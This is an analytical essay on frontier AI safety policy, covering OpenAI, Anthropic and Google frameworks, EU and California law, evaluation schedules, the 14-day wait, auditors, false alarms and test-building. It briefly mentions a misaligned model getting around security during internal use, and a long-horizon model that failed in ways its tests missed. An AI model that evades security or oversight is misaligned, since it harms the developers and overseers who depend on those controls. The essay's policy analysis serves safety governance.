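OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels for each danger. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. "High" therefore works partly as an alert threshold for "Critical". A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticizes the framework for not specifying how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

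### What the law adds

Laws in the European Union and California now refer to these frameworks. A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give regulators a framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. It is hard to show, for example, that a company has broken a promise to test "regularly".

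METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a more useful requirement from the EU code. For each risk, a developer must define measurable levels, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. This comes close to requiring a threshold above the model's current level, as Bova and colleagues recommend, but a company could define a level without having a good test for it.

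| | When a new assessment is due | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | when it releases a significantly more capable model; within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risk | risk report every 3 to 6 months |
| Google, April 2026 | before a new frontier model's first external release; after a meaningful rise in capability | none |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | before release, and during development for the highest level of danger | none |
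| EU code of practice | at trigger points that the developer defines | report on the most capable models reconsidered at least every 6 months |
| California's SB 53 | as the developer's own framework says | summary of risks from internal use every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the EU code, including the six-month rule. The rule limits how long a company can go without reconsidering its report, but reconsidering a report doesn't necessarily involve running new tests. Neither law shortens the interval when progress speeds up.

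Some smaller developers have made firmer promises. METR found that nine of the twelve companies addressed when or how often to test in their policies. The South Korean company Naver aimed to test every three months, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold.

### Checks before staff use a model

Most of these rules concern the public release of models. But companies usually use their most capable models internally first, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misaligned model could do serious harm there, for example by getting around security. A test just before release would then come too late.

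*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when a small group of staff used a model trained for very long tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. The limited trial worked as a safety measure because few people had access and someone was watching, but it also showed that passing the earlier tests had meant less than the company thought.

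OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how, by November, the company required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes an earlier requirement, that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

Reviewing models at each stage adapts to the pace of progress better than a fixed schedule does, because a company that produces models faster has to review them more often. It also catches a large jump in capability at the first stage, before many people have used the model. But it misses improvements in tools after the review, such as those that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%. To catch those, a company would need to test existing models regularly.

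### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he promises that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He calls this an experiment. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

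Two weeks may be enough for a METR time-horizon evaluation, but it is too short for a laboratory trial with novices or a study like METR's eleven-week investigation of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for a law. Ninety days would be just long enough for the METR study.

The promise only sets a waiting period, so as worded it lets Anthropic start using the model on day 15 even if nobody has finished testing it. Keeping the model out of such research until it had passed a review would give more protection, and might take less than two weeks for a model that was easy to assess.

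Critics mostly object that the two-week wait is too short to slow progress. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models would lead to extremely capable AI, in which case the waits would add only 12 weeks in total. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and international agreement. Neither objection is a strong reason against using the wait for testing. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 9% in two weeks, so a test completed in that time is still nearly up to date.

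### Outside auditors

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. The agreement carries out voluntary commitments, and the hiring deadline doesn't settle how often the auditors will test or what they will see.

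An auditor can shorten the notice lag by finding problems that a company has overlooked or would prefer not to mention, much as METR did when it checked Anthropic's August report. But a review adds to the delay if the company has to wait for it. Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. If it waited for them before adding safeguards, the extra month would increase the buffer it needs by about a fifth at the current doubling time.

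Amodei wants the law to require companies to have evaluators working inside them, with access similar to employees'. These evaluators could see results as they came in, so they would not need a separate month for review, but they might also grow close to the people they were checking. Anthropic tries to prevent this among its own outside reviewers. Under its policy, they must have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income.

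### Continuous testing and false alarms

More frequent tests produce more false alarms. Suppose a test wrongly signals danger 5% of the time and its errors are independent. A developer that runs it twice a year has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm that year. Monthly testing raises the chance to 46%, and weekly testing raises it to 93%. In practice, a test repeated on the same model will tend to make the same mistake, so there would be fewer separate false alarms, but some would recur.

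False alarms take staff time to investigate, and they can lead a company to add unnecessary filters that block harmless questions. After several false alarms, people may also stop taking the next one seriously. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to good testing and note that people often dismiss early warnings as false positives when they have a deadline to meet. Google's framework lets the company raise an alert threshold if a model that has crossed it is still far from dangerous and the risk remains acceptable. Raising the threshold is reasonable if the alarm was too sensitive, but a company in a hurry would want to raise it anyway.

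Evaluators can cut costs by running a quick automated test often and a thorough one only when the quick test raises an alarm. If each test gives a false alarm 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a year of weekly testing leads to two or three thorough tests and about a 12% chance that a false alarm gets through both. But the thorough test may also dismiss a real alarm. Google already uses lighter versions of its tests in some cases to confirm that an updated model remains below its thresholds.

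Companies can also monitor their models continuously. OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin, which is a lot for a company already short of it. Monitoring is good at catching a model that misbehaves, as in OpenAI's trial with staff. It is less useful for finding out whether a model could help with a weapon, because perhaps nobody has asked it to yet.

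Alternatively, developers can assume that a new model could be dangerous before tests show that it is. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could pose a "High" cybersecurity risk (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). Safeguards are then ready whatever the tests show, so a missed warning does less damage. As with other precautionary ratings, legitimate users bear some of the burden. The company also still has to know when a model reaches the next level, "Critical".

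### Building tests ahead of need

All of these measures depend on tests that are hard enough. METR took more than six months to replace its saturated tasks. If a new set takes six months to build and capability doubles every 3.6 months, models will be about three times as capable when the set is ready as when work began. For the set to remain useful for another six months, its tasks have to be about ten times as demanding as those the best model could do when work began.

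Tests like that are expensive, and their designers have to guess what a much better model will find difficult, and some guesses will be wrong. Anthropic could wait until a model beat its hiring test before redesigning it. But a developer that needs a realistic test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, or carry out a long attack on a copy of a real network, can't count on building one after the old test fails.

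A developer can start with the tests that would take longest to replace. By the same calculation, a test that takes a month to rebuild needs only about 1.2 times as much difficulty in reserve, while one that takes a year needs ten times. Laboratory trials may take even longer, because researchers have to recruit participants and wait for cells to grow. But the developer can finish recruiting, agree the protocol and book the laboratory before the model exists, then begin the trial as soon as training ends.
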